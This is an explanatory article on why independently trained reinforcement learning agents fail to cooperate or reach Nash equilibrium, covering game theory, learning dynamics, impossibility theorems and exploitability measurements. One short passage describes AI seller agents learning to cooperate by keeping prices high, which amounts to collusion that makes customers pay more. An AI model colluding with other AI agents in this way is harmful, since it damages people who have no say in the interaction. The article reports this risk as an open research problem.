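# Why Independently Trained Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Fail to Cooperate or Reach Equilibrium, and What Memory and Algorithm Choice Change

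## The games, the learning methods and what counts as failure

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its applications include warehouse robots, self-driving cars, team video games and automated trading. The simplest approach is to give each agent an algorithm designed for a single learner and let it treat the other agents as part of its environment. This often works, but it can fail in several ways. What counts as failure depends largely on whether a study tested for cooperation or for equilibrium, a situation in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Cooperation and equilibrium coincide in some games, but in others the agents can achieve only one of them.

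### From one learner to several

A single reinforcement learner works in a loop. At each time step it observes the state of its environment (the positions of objects on a grid, say), chooses an action and receives a reward, which is just a number. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and an action with a poor immediate reward may still lead somewhere good, so the agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time:

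r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a common choice in experiments, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. At γ = 0.4, a reward five steps away keeps about 1%. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends after any given step. Under both interpretations, γ is part of the problem definition, not a tunable parameter of the algorithm.

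With several agents, the loop becomes a stochastic game, a model that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a set of agents, a set of states, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. Unlike in the single-agent case, the next state and each agent's reward depend on the actions of all the agents. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a foraging task in which robots move about a grid collecting apples. Every robot and every apple has a level. Robots can pick up an apple only if they stand next to it, try at the same time and have levels that add up to at least the apple's level. Whether a low-level robot earns anything from a high-level apple therefore depends on what other robots do.

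One way to train such agents is joint control, in which a single policy receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's actions. This turns the game back into a problem for one learner, but the number of joint actions grows quickly. Three robots with six actions each have 6³ = 216 joint actions, and every further robot multiplies the number by six. A single learner also needs a single reward. Where the agents' interests differ, someone has to decide how to combine their rewards, and Albrecht and colleagues note that there may be no combination that leads to an equilibrium.

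In independent learning, each agent runs its own learning algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This takes little computation and suits settings such as financial markets, where competitors don't intend to share information. The drawback is non-stationarity, meaning that each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Independent learners can still do well. Albrecht and colleagues put two robots and two apples on an 11 by 11 grid and compared joint control with independent learning. Both used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state. The independent learners improved faster because each had only 6 actions to explore in every state, while the joint controller had 36. Both approaches eventually learned the same optimal 13-step plan.

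Researchers use "independent" more loosely than the definition suggests. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) applies the term even to agents that act separately but share one network, which trains on the experience of every agent (parameter sharing).

In a middle approach, agents may use shared information while they train, but each must act on its own information afterwards. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes this as the most common arrangement, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant one for cooperative tasks. The shared part is often a centralised critic, a network that estimates future reward from all the agents' information. The critic guides training and is not used afterwards. MAPPO, a widely used example,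 is a version of the PPO algorithm with a centralised critic.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in theory, a centralized critic, which sees everything, does not improve cooperation over separate critics, though its estimates may be easier to learn. Albrecht and colleagues are more hopeful about centralized critics because better estimates can make learning more stable. The two positions are probably compatible, since the proof is theoretical and a centralized critic could still help in practice while real critics are inaccurate.

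### Three games with two actions

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Write Uᵢ for agent i's expected return, π for the policies of all the agents and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except i. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π).

Nothing in this condition requires the returns to be high.

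The smallest games have one state and last one round, so a table can show the whole game when there are two players with two actions each. The payoffs below are from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
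| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 4 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Because defecting earns more in both cases, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives each player 1 point, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

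Chicken models two drivers heading straight for each other, and cooperating means swerving. Swerving is better against a driver who stays on course (1 instead of 0), and staying on course is better against a driver who swerves (4 instead of 3). So the pure equilibria, where nobody randomises, are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time, for an expected payoff of 2 each.

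In the Stag Hunt, cooperating means hunting a stag, which takes two hunters, and defecting means hunting a hare, which a hunter can catch alone. Each hunter does best by matching the other, earning 4 instead of 3 when the other hunts stag and 1 instead of 0 when the other hunts hare, so both matching outcomes are pure equilibria. The stag pair is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, but a hunter who is unsure of the partner may still prefer the hare. Payoffs vary between authors. Albrecht and colleagues give two hare hunters 2 each, which keeps the same pure equilibria but makes the hare a safer choice.

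The payoffs have conventional names, which *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* sets out: R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma when

- R > P and R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being the sucker;
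- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Greed and fear here are differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states explicitly that the words do not refer to feelings or thought processes. Greed, T − R, is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear, P − S, is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both equal 1, so both favour defection. In Chicken greed is 1 and fear is −1, because a player facing a defector does better by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt greed is −1 and fear is 1, so the only reason to defect is the risk that the partner will defect. Convincing a player that the partner will cooperate therefore removes the reason to defect in the Stag Hunt, creates one in Chicken, and makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

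Definitions of a dilemma differ. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the highest total payoff the players could achieve to the total at the worst equilibrium, and counts any game with a ratio above 1 as a dilemma. The ratio is 6/2 = 3 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 8/2 = 4 for the Stag Hunt and 6/4 = 1.5 for Chicken, whose worst equilibrium is the randomised one, so all three qualify. The paper also gives a stricter definition that excludes the Stag Hunt because it requires players to have an incentive to abandon cooperation.

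Cooperation is harder to define when it takes many steps. In Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues designed, two agents collect apples on a grid, and either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other after two hits. No single action counts as defecting, so the researchers classified whole policies by how often they fired. They took peaceable policies from runs with plentiful apples or brief removals, and aggressive ones from runs with scarce apples and long removals. Then they played the policies against one another and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two table, which turned out to be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This method extends the definition of a social dilemma to stochastic games, but the cut-off between cooperating and defecting is somewhat arbitrary because many policies fall in between.

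### DQN, A2C and PPO

DQN (deep Q-network) is the main value-based method. Its neural network uses the agent's observations to estimate the long-run reward of each available action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of random moves it makes to explore. To keep training stable, DQN learns from random samples of stored experience and calculates its targets with a copy of the network that it updates only occasionally.

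A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. One network, the actor, outputs those probabilities, and another, the critic, estimates the expected return from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if worse.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also has an actor and a critic, but it removes the incentive to change the action probabilities much in one round of updates. This reduces the risk that one bad update ruins a good policy, and it lets the agent train several times on each fresh batch of experience.

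In Chicken, an A2C or PPO agent can represent a policy of swerving half the time, but a DQN agent that has stopped exploring cannot, because it plays a single action in each situation unless two of its value estimates tie. The methods also differ in how quickly they adapt to a partner whose behaviour is changing, which depends on their update rules and on the age of the experience they learn from.

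### What an agent remembers and what it trains on

Memory, in the sense that matters for cooperation, is the past information that an agent's policy can use when it chooses its next action. Memory length is the number of past observations or rounds it can use. Designers give an agent memory either by feeding it the last few observations together or by using a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary of the past from step to step. DQN's replay buffer, which stores past experience, is not memory in this sense because it is used only during training.

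An agent can have a large replay buffer and a policy with no memory. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, each agent kept 100,000 past transitions in its buffer by default, and a million in some runs, but its policy received only the current view of the grid. An agent could not respond to an attack from ten steps earlier unless the attack had left a visible trace. By contrast, an A2C agent with a recurrent network has no replay buffer but can carry a summary of the whole episode.

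In repeated games, this difference determines which strategies are possible. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, copies the other player's previous move, so it needs a memory of exactly one round. No buffer can replace that memory, however large it is. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a policy without memory can sustain only the equilibrium of the single-round game, while one bit of recurrent state is enough to sustain cooperation.

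### Settling, equilibrium and cooperation

Independent learners may never settle on fixed policies, because each keeps responding to changes in the others. Training then stops only when the training budget runs out. Failing to settle is not always bad for the agents. Albrecht and colleagues report a 2010 analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes in which idealised Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma can remain chaotic and still earn a higher average reward than they would at equilibrium.

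Agents may also settle on strategies that are not an equilibrium, meaning that one of them could still gain by deviating. A flat learning curve cannot rule this out, because it shows only that rewards have stopped changing. The proper check is to freeze all the agents but one, retrain that one from scratch against them, and see whether it gains, repeating this for each agent. The possible gain from deviating is called the exploitability of the outcome, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. A gain proves that the agents were not at an equilibrium, but with neural networks, finding no gain may only mean that the retraining was poor.

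Low exploitability does not guarantee a good outcome either. Albrecht and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium gives each player 100. In another outcome, each player gets 1 and can gain at most 1 by deviating alone. That outcome is close to equilibrium as measured by exploitability, but each player gets 99 less than at the equilibrium itself.

Agents can also fail by reaching an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another available one. The textbook case is a stag hunt in which both players hunt hare. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) may provide a recent example. Its PPO agents harvested a shared resource in a simulation called the Commons Game, and they consistently ended up over-harvesting across a range of settings, even with longer training. The paper calls this a "tragic equilibrium". That may be right, but agents that were merely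 stuck would look the same, and the paper's DQN agents behaved differently in the long run despite having the same rewards. Without a check for whether any agent could gain by changing only its own policy, we can't tell whether the PPO agents had reached an equilibrium.

Finally, the agents may cooperate. The three small games show why cooperation cannot be ranked as the best outcome, with equilibrium second.

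| Where the players settle | Payoffs | Most that one player could gain by switching | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate | 3, 3 | 1 | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Chicken, both cooperate | 3, 3 | 1 | No |
| Chicken, one defects | 4, 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Chicken, both defect | 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Stag Hunt, both cooperate | 4, 4 | 0 | Yes |
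| Stag Hunt, both defect | 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, agents reach equilibrium when both defect, so a learning algorithm that always finds the equilibrium succeeds by that standard but never cooperates. Agents can cooperate and reach equilibrium at the same time only in the Stag Hunt.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the players can remember earlier rounds. Suppose each player threatens to defect forever after the other's first defection. With discount factor γ, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting now and being punished afterwards is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 1/3 or more. Below that, no threat is strong enough to sustain it, so the experimenter's choice of γ determines whether lasting cooperation can be an equilibrium.

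Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the repeated game. When players are patient, other equilibria can produce roughly any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least 1. This is why *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* concludes that a report of agents reaching an equilibrium of the repeated game "conveys almost nothing".

In practice, learners tend to end up at the low-payoff end of that range. Defection is the only equilibrium in the one-shot game, but these agents failed to reach better equilibria that were available in the repeated game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), independent A2C agents that could see the whole history of play but had trained only against other learners ended in defection. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes the same result for isolated pairs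 of learners that each follow their own payoff gradient.

Cooperation benefits the players who cooperate, but not necessarily anyone else. Suppose the two players are sellers who cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. If both keep prices high, each earns 3. If only one undercuts, it takes the customers and earns 4, while its rival earns 0. If both cut prices, each earns 1. Mutual defection is a failure for the sellers, but their customers benefit from the lower prices that competition is supposed to produce. When the sellers cooperate, they are colluding, and their customers pay more. The payoffs don't include this loss because the customers are not players.

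*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) accordingly lists collusion as a separate failure, alongside miscoordination (agents with a common goal fail to act together) and conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate). *Institutional AI* (2026), which is about collusion between AI sellers, lists distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem. In a simulated market, a competition regulator would therefore prefer agents that never learn to cooperate, an outcome usually scored as a failure.

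## Why agents that learn at the same time may never settle

When independent learners share an environment, each change in one agent's policy can give the others a reason to change theirs. These changes eventually stop in some games and continue indefinitely in others. Theorems establish which outcome occurs in some cases, though mostly for agents much simpler than deep networks. All of this work is about whether agents reach Nash equilibrium, not whether they cooperate.

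### How other agents become part of the environment

Suppose agent i takes action aᵢ in state s while the others take the joint action a₋ᵢ. Write T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the probability that the next state is s′, and Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for agent i's reward. Agent i can't choose a₋ᵢ, so its own action has an effect only on average, over everything the others might do:

T̃ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

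R̃ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over the others' joint actions, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that their current policies produce a₋ᵢ in state s. Agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem as long as those policies stay fixed. Independent learning is non-stationary because T̃ᵢ and R̃ᵢ generally change when any of those policies changes, even though the game itself (T and Rᵢ) stays the same.

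In Chicken, for instance, a fairly small change in one driver's policy can reverse which action is better for the other. Let p be the probability that the other driver swerves. Swerving then earns 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average, and staying on course earns 4p. Staying on course is better at p = 0.6, by 2.4 to 2.2, but swerving is better at p = 0.4, by 1.8 to 1.6.

Proofs that single-agent algorithms converge don't apply when several agents learn at the same time. In a single-agent problem, tabular Q-learning finds the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate falls at a suitable speed. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the agent can undo any initial error, but their squares must add up to a finite number, so that random noise averages out. The proof works because every update pulls the estimates, on average, towards one fixed set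 of correct values. With several learners, the correct values change during training, and a falling learning rate may make learning worse because the agent follows those changes more slowly.

Albrecht and colleagues point out that a lone learner also has moving targets, since it calculates them from its own changing estimates. But the rules of its environment stay fixed. With several learners, the rules appear to change and depend on the history of the interaction, so an agent can no longer predict the next state from the current one alone. DQN's replay buffer adds a further problem because it holds experience of partners' outdated policies.

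Independent learners have no guarantee of convergence, but they can still settle, and the two foraging robots did settle on the optimal plan. Proving that learners will not settle requires a specific game and a specific learning rule.

### Matching pennies, step by step

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time, because an opponent can exploit any bias.

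Let player 1 show heads with probability ½ + x and player 2 with probability ½ + y, so that x and y measure how far each is from the 50:50 mix. Player 1's expected payoff, the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch, works out at 4xy. Player 2's is −4xy. Now let both players use gradient ascent, the simplest policy-gradient method: each repeatedly changes its own probability in whichever direction raises its payoff, by an amount proportional to the slope. Player 1's slope is 4y and player 2's is −4x. With step size η, the simultaneous updates are

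x → x + 4ηy

y → y − 4ηx.

Squaring the new values and adding them, the cross terms 8ηxy and −8ηxy cancel, which leaves

(x + 4ηy)² + (y − 4ηx)² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²).

So every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + 16η²). At η = 0.05, the players move about 2% further away with each update. They also turn by about 11 degrees per step, so they circle the equilibrium once in about 32 steps and nearly double their distance with each circuit. Starting at a distance of 0.1, they reach 0.5 after about 82 steps. Soon afterwards, one of them shows the same side every time. Probabilities can't go beyond 0 or 1, so the spiral stops growing, but the players keep circling.

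The factor is above 1 for every positive η, so smaller steps only slow the drift. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle at a constant distance from 50:50. Player 1 always moves towards matching player 2's bias, player 2 always moves away from player 1's, and they both stop only if both are exactly at 50:50.

Average rewards can settle even when the policies do not. Albrecht and colleagues describe a 2000 proof by Singh, Kearns and Mansour that covers all two-player, two-action games. It shows that with infinitely small steps, either the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the average rewards converge to the rewards of a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the average reward would approach the equilibrium value of zero while the policies kept cycling. The guarantee is weak in practice because a player may do very badly for long periods as long as it does well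 in others.

Whether agents settle depends on the learning rule as well as the game. Wunder, Littman and Babes analysed idealised Q-learners and found that they converge to equilibrium in a class of games that includes matching pennies. The learners fail to converge in games that, like matching pennies, have a single, randomised equilibrium, but in which some pair of fixed actions would give both players a higher payoff than the equilibrium does.

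One way to repair gradient ascent is to vary the step size. Under Bowling and Veloso's 2002 rule, "win or learn fast", a player takes small steps when it is doing better than its equilibrium policy would and large steps when it is doing worse. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players' policies spiral inward instead of circling, and they provably reach a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game. However, each player must know an equilibrium policy of its own, and computing one generally requires the other player's payoffs.

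A more practical repair is to pull both players towards uniform play. Suppose each slope gains a term of strength c that points back to the 50:50 mix. The updates become

x → (1 − cη)x + 4ηy

y → (1 − cη)y − 4ηx,

and the cross terms cancel as before, so the distance now changes by the factor √((1 − cη)² + 16η²). With c = 1 and η = 0.05 this is √0.9425, or about 0.97. Instead of growing by 2% a step, the distance shrinks by 3%, and it halves about every 23 steps.

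Policy-gradient methods often include such a pull as an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. For two actions, entropy near the 50:50 mix is approximately ln 2 − 2x², which has a slope of −4x. A bonus with coefficient τ therefore gives a pull of c = 4τ, so c = 1 corresponds to τ = 0.25.

The pull has to be strong enough for the step size, because the distance shrinks only if η is below 2c/(c² + 16). At η = 0.05, c must be about 0.4 or more, which corresponds to an entropy coefficient of about 0.1. A coefficient of 0.01 would stabilise the players only at step sizes below 0.005. These thresholds apply to players that adjust their probabilities directly and know the exact slopes, so the numbers don't carry over to PPO. But they show why a weak entropy bonus and large updates might be a bad combination.

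### Two impossibility theorems

Matching pennies shows that one learning rule can fail to reach equilibrium, but the problem is broader. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no rule in a large class, which they call uncoupled, reaches equilibrium in every game. Under an uncoupled rule, the change in a player's strategy may depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Independent learners have even less information than this allows.

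The theorem applies to smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on the current strategies. For some games with a single Nash equilibrium, no uncoupled rule of this kind can guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game close to them. Convergence here means that play approaches the equilibrium from every starting point and that small disturbances near it die out at an exponential rate. The players don't have to be rational or even try to improve their payoffs, so the obstacle is purely a lack of information.

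One of the proofs uses a three-player game in which each player has two actions. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. The only equilibrium is for all three to play 50:50. Player 3's payoffs can be changed slightly so that, in the new equilibrium, player 1 plays its first action 51% of the time and the others stay at 50:50. A rule that always finds equilibrium must keep player 1 at 51% in this new game. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games and its rule can't use player 3's, so player 1 must also stay at 51% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%. It has no tendency of its own to return, and by the same argument neither do the other two. The rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink must then add up to zero, so the equilibrium can't be stable, because stability would require all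 the rates to be negative.

An entropy bonus supplies this missing tendency to return, but it pulls towards uniform play, which is usually not the equilibrium. In a version of matching pennies where player 1 wins 3 points when both show heads, each player shows heads a third of the time at equilibrium. With a pull of c = 1 the players settle, but player 1 shows heads about 36% of the time and player 2 about 31%. A weaker pull would bring them closer to equilibrium, but they would need smaller steps to settle.

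Hart and Mas-Colell list exceptions. Uncoupled rules can converge in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in some games with aligned interests, because a player in these games can infer something about the other's payoffs from its own. In general, uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, a looser kind of equilibrium in which the players' actions may be coordinated, as if by a shared signal.

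Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, dropped the restriction on information. Their theorem allows a rule to use every player's payoffs, provided that it is continuous and deterministic and that the next strategies depend only on the current ones. They give a two-player game with three actions each in which any such rule has at least one of three defects: from some starting points the players cycle forever, or they settle somewhere that isn't a Nash equilibrium, or they start at a Nash equilibrium and leave it. A rule that led players from every starting point to one chosen equilibrium would always reach it, but would have the third defect because it would lead players away from the other equilibria.

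The proof is topological and uses a theorem of Charles Conley's from the 1970s, which *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) also explains. By this theorem, a system of this kind always approaches its "chain recurrent" points, the points to which it can return if we allow arbitrarily small jumps along the way. For a rule with none of the three defects, these points would have to be exactly the Nash equilibria. In the chosen game, the equilibria form a closed loop inside a solid space of possible strategies. No continuous motion can draw the whole space onto that loop, just as one can't shrink a disc onto its rim without tearing it, so the system can't approach the loop from every starting point.

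The game is a special case, because tiny changes to its payoffs break up the loop into separate equilibria. For games without such coincidences in their payoffs, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule with none of the defects. The rule isn't very useful for learning, because it requires computing an equilibrium first, and no known algorithm can do that efficiently in general. They also prove a version of the impossibility result for approximate equilibria, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, with ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. This version covers a whole region of games rather than isolated cases. But it requires players to stay at every approximate equilibrium, so it counts leaving one for an exact equilibrium as a failure.

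These theorems show that learning fails to reach equilibrium in some games, but they don't predict how deep networks will behave in a typical one. Training deep networks also breaks the theorems' assumptions, because it is random and depends on the past through replay buffers and the optimiser's internal state. Randomness can make a difference. Milionis and colleagues note that one of the random rules in Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006) converges to approximate equilibria despite being uncoupled. However, Hart and Mas-Colell had observed in 2003 that the only general convergence results came from variants of exhaustive search, which would be hopeless for policies with millions of parameters.

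### Where policy gradients do reach equilibrium

Gradient ascent behaves much better when the agents are, in effect, climbing the same hill. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as a stochastic game with a single function Φ, the potential, such that whenever one agent changes its policy, its own return changes by exactly as much as Φ does:

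Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

The equation must hold for every agent and every starting state. It does in team games where all agents receive the same reward, with their shared return as Φ. Since the slope of each agent's return with respect to its own policy equals that of Φ, the agents' separate updates add up to one step of gradient ascent on Φ, so nothing makes them circle.

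Leonardos and colleagues prove that if all agents use gradient ascent with exact gradients and a small enough step size, their policies will form an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium at some point within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If the agents instead estimate the gradients from sampled play and keep exploring, the number is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted error takes 64 times as many steps instead of 4. The agents must see the full state and store a separate probability for each action in each state. The theorem guarantees that some set of policies reached during training is close to equilibrium, but it may not be the last set, and the equilibrium may not be a good one.

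Convergence may have little to do with cooperation, as the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma shows. It is a potential game because we can set Φ to 0 when both players cooperate, 1 when one defects and 2 when both defect, and each player's gain from defecting then always matches the rise in Φ. Φ is highest at mutual defection, so the theorem guarantees that gradient learners end up defecting. The idealised Q-learners mentioned earlier can stay chaotic in the same game and earn more.

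It isn't always obvious whether a game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues construct a two-state game in which rewards don't depend on actions. Agent A receives 2 for every step spent in the first state, agent B receives 2 for every step spent in the second, and the state switches whenever the agents choose different actions. Each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But in the first state, A wants to match B's action to stay there and B wants to mismatch A's to leave, so the game as a whole is a form of matching pennies, a conflict that the rewards alone don't show.

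Their experiment suggests that agents can converge with much larger step sizes than the theorem requires. Eight agents repeatedly chose among four locations, preferring crowded ones, but too much crowding triggered a penalized state that lasted until they spread out. The theorem requires a step size of about 10⁻⁸. With a step size of 10⁻⁴, thousands of times larger, the agents reached the expected equilibrium in all ten runs, but at 10⁻³ they no longer converged consistently.

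For the opposite case of pure conflict, *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) studies two-player zero-sum stochastic games in which each player sees the state, its own actions and its rewards, but not the opponent's actions. Both players keep exploring, and the game has some chance of ending at every step. The paper proves that if one player learns much more slowly than the other, the slower player's policies, averaged over training, do nearly as well against a worst-case opponent as any policy could. For a target error ε, the slower player uses a step size of order ε^10.5 and the faster one ε⁶. The number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with 1/ε and the size of the game.

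Matching pennies shows why different learning speeds help and why the guarantee covers only one player. If player 2 learns 100 times as fast as player 1, its policy swings between all heads and all tails, exploiting any bias in player 1 almost at once. With small steps, player 1 then stays within about 0.05 of the 50:50 mix, but player 2's policy is highly exploitable most of the time. With equal speeds, as Daskalakis and colleagues note, the players may cycle. They also acknowledge that somebody has to decide in advance which player learns faster, so the players aren't fully independent.

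Both convergence proofs depend on the fact that, when policies are stored in tables, an agent that can't improve its policy by any small change already has a best response to the others. In a neural network, changing the policy in one state also changes it in others, and training can get stuck at a policy that isn't a best response. Neither proof covers agents that see only part of the state. Many games of interest, including markets with several sellers and many social dilemmas that unfold over time, are neither zero-sum nor potential games.

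### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

When no theorem applies, researchers have to measure how far trained agents are from equilibrium. Exploitability adds up what each agent could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are:

Σᵢ [max Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π)],

where each maximum is over all policies πᵢ′ that agent i could use. Some studies divide the sum by the number of agents. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, do so for two-player zero-sum games, where the result equals the average payoff of a worst-case opponent that plays each side half the time. In matching pennies it comes to |x| + |y|, which is 0 at equilibrium and 1 if both players always show the same side. In the altered version with the 3-point prize, the players that settled at 36% and 31% heads have an exploitability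 of about 0.05.

Calculating the maximum exactly means solving a reinforcement learning problem for each agent, so in large games researchers usually rely on the retraining check described earlier. The gain it finds is a lower bound on the maximum, because a better policy than the retrained agent's may exist. Suppose player 2 shows heads 60% of the time in matching pennies. The best response is to show heads every time, which earns 0.2 per round. A retrained agent that has learned to show heads only 75% of the time earns 0.1, so the check would detect only half of player 2's weakness.

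A lower bound can also distort comparisons between algorithms, since a policy may score well only because it is hard to train against. Research on markets uses tests with a similar purpose, in which one simulated seller changes its price and the others respond, but these tests usually try only a few price changes.

### How close tuned methods come in zero-sum games

For years, researchers generally considered simple policy-gradient methods unsuitable for competitive games with hidden information, where play tends to cycle as it does in matching pennies. They instead built specialised algorithms on game-theoretic methods with convergence guarantees. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the simple methods had only been badly tuned, and they tested this by computing exploitability exactly instead of relying on lower bounds.

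They wrote software that calculates it in about 30 to 90 seconds for five two-player games. One is Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite edges), each under two sets of rules, on small boards where players can't see each other's moves. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million information states (distinct situations as a player sees them), compared with 936 in Leduc poker, a common test game in earlier work.

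The study compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant of it called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which adds explicit penalties for straying from a reference policy and for changing too much in one update. The specialised ones were:

- NFSP, which learns responses to the opponent's average past play;
- PSRO, which builds up a pool of policies, each trained against a mixture of earlier ones;
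- ESCHER, which minimises regret, the amount by which other actions would have done better;
- R-NaD, a policy-gradient method with a special form of regularisation.

For each algorithm in each game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best settings with ten new seeds each, which added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

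PPO, PPG and MMD performed best overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO sometimes found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex, but in both versions its median exploitability across settings was 1, meaning a best-responding opponent would win every game. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

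The size of the entropy bonus mattered a great deal. The general methods did best on average with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the PPO defaults in seven popular software libraries run from 0 to 0.01. Those defaults suit single-agent problems, where there is no opponent to circle around. The better results with larger coefficients fit the calculation for matching pennies, in which a weak pull fails to stop the spiral, and the low defaults may explain much of PPO's poor reputation in these games. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) add some theoretical support. They prove that a policy-gradient method playing against itself comes close, at some point in training, to a regularised equilibrium, one that the pull has shifted slightly.

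In a check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues measured an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 for MMD in the hidden-move version of tic-tac-toe and about 0.20 in one version of Hex. An exploitability of 0.20 means a best-responding opponent would win 60% of games if there are no draws. That is far better than losing every game, but exact solvers that store a table for the whole game reached about 0.001 or less in both games. In preliminary tests, all the learning algorithms were still improving at 10 million steps, so longer training would probably narrow the gap.

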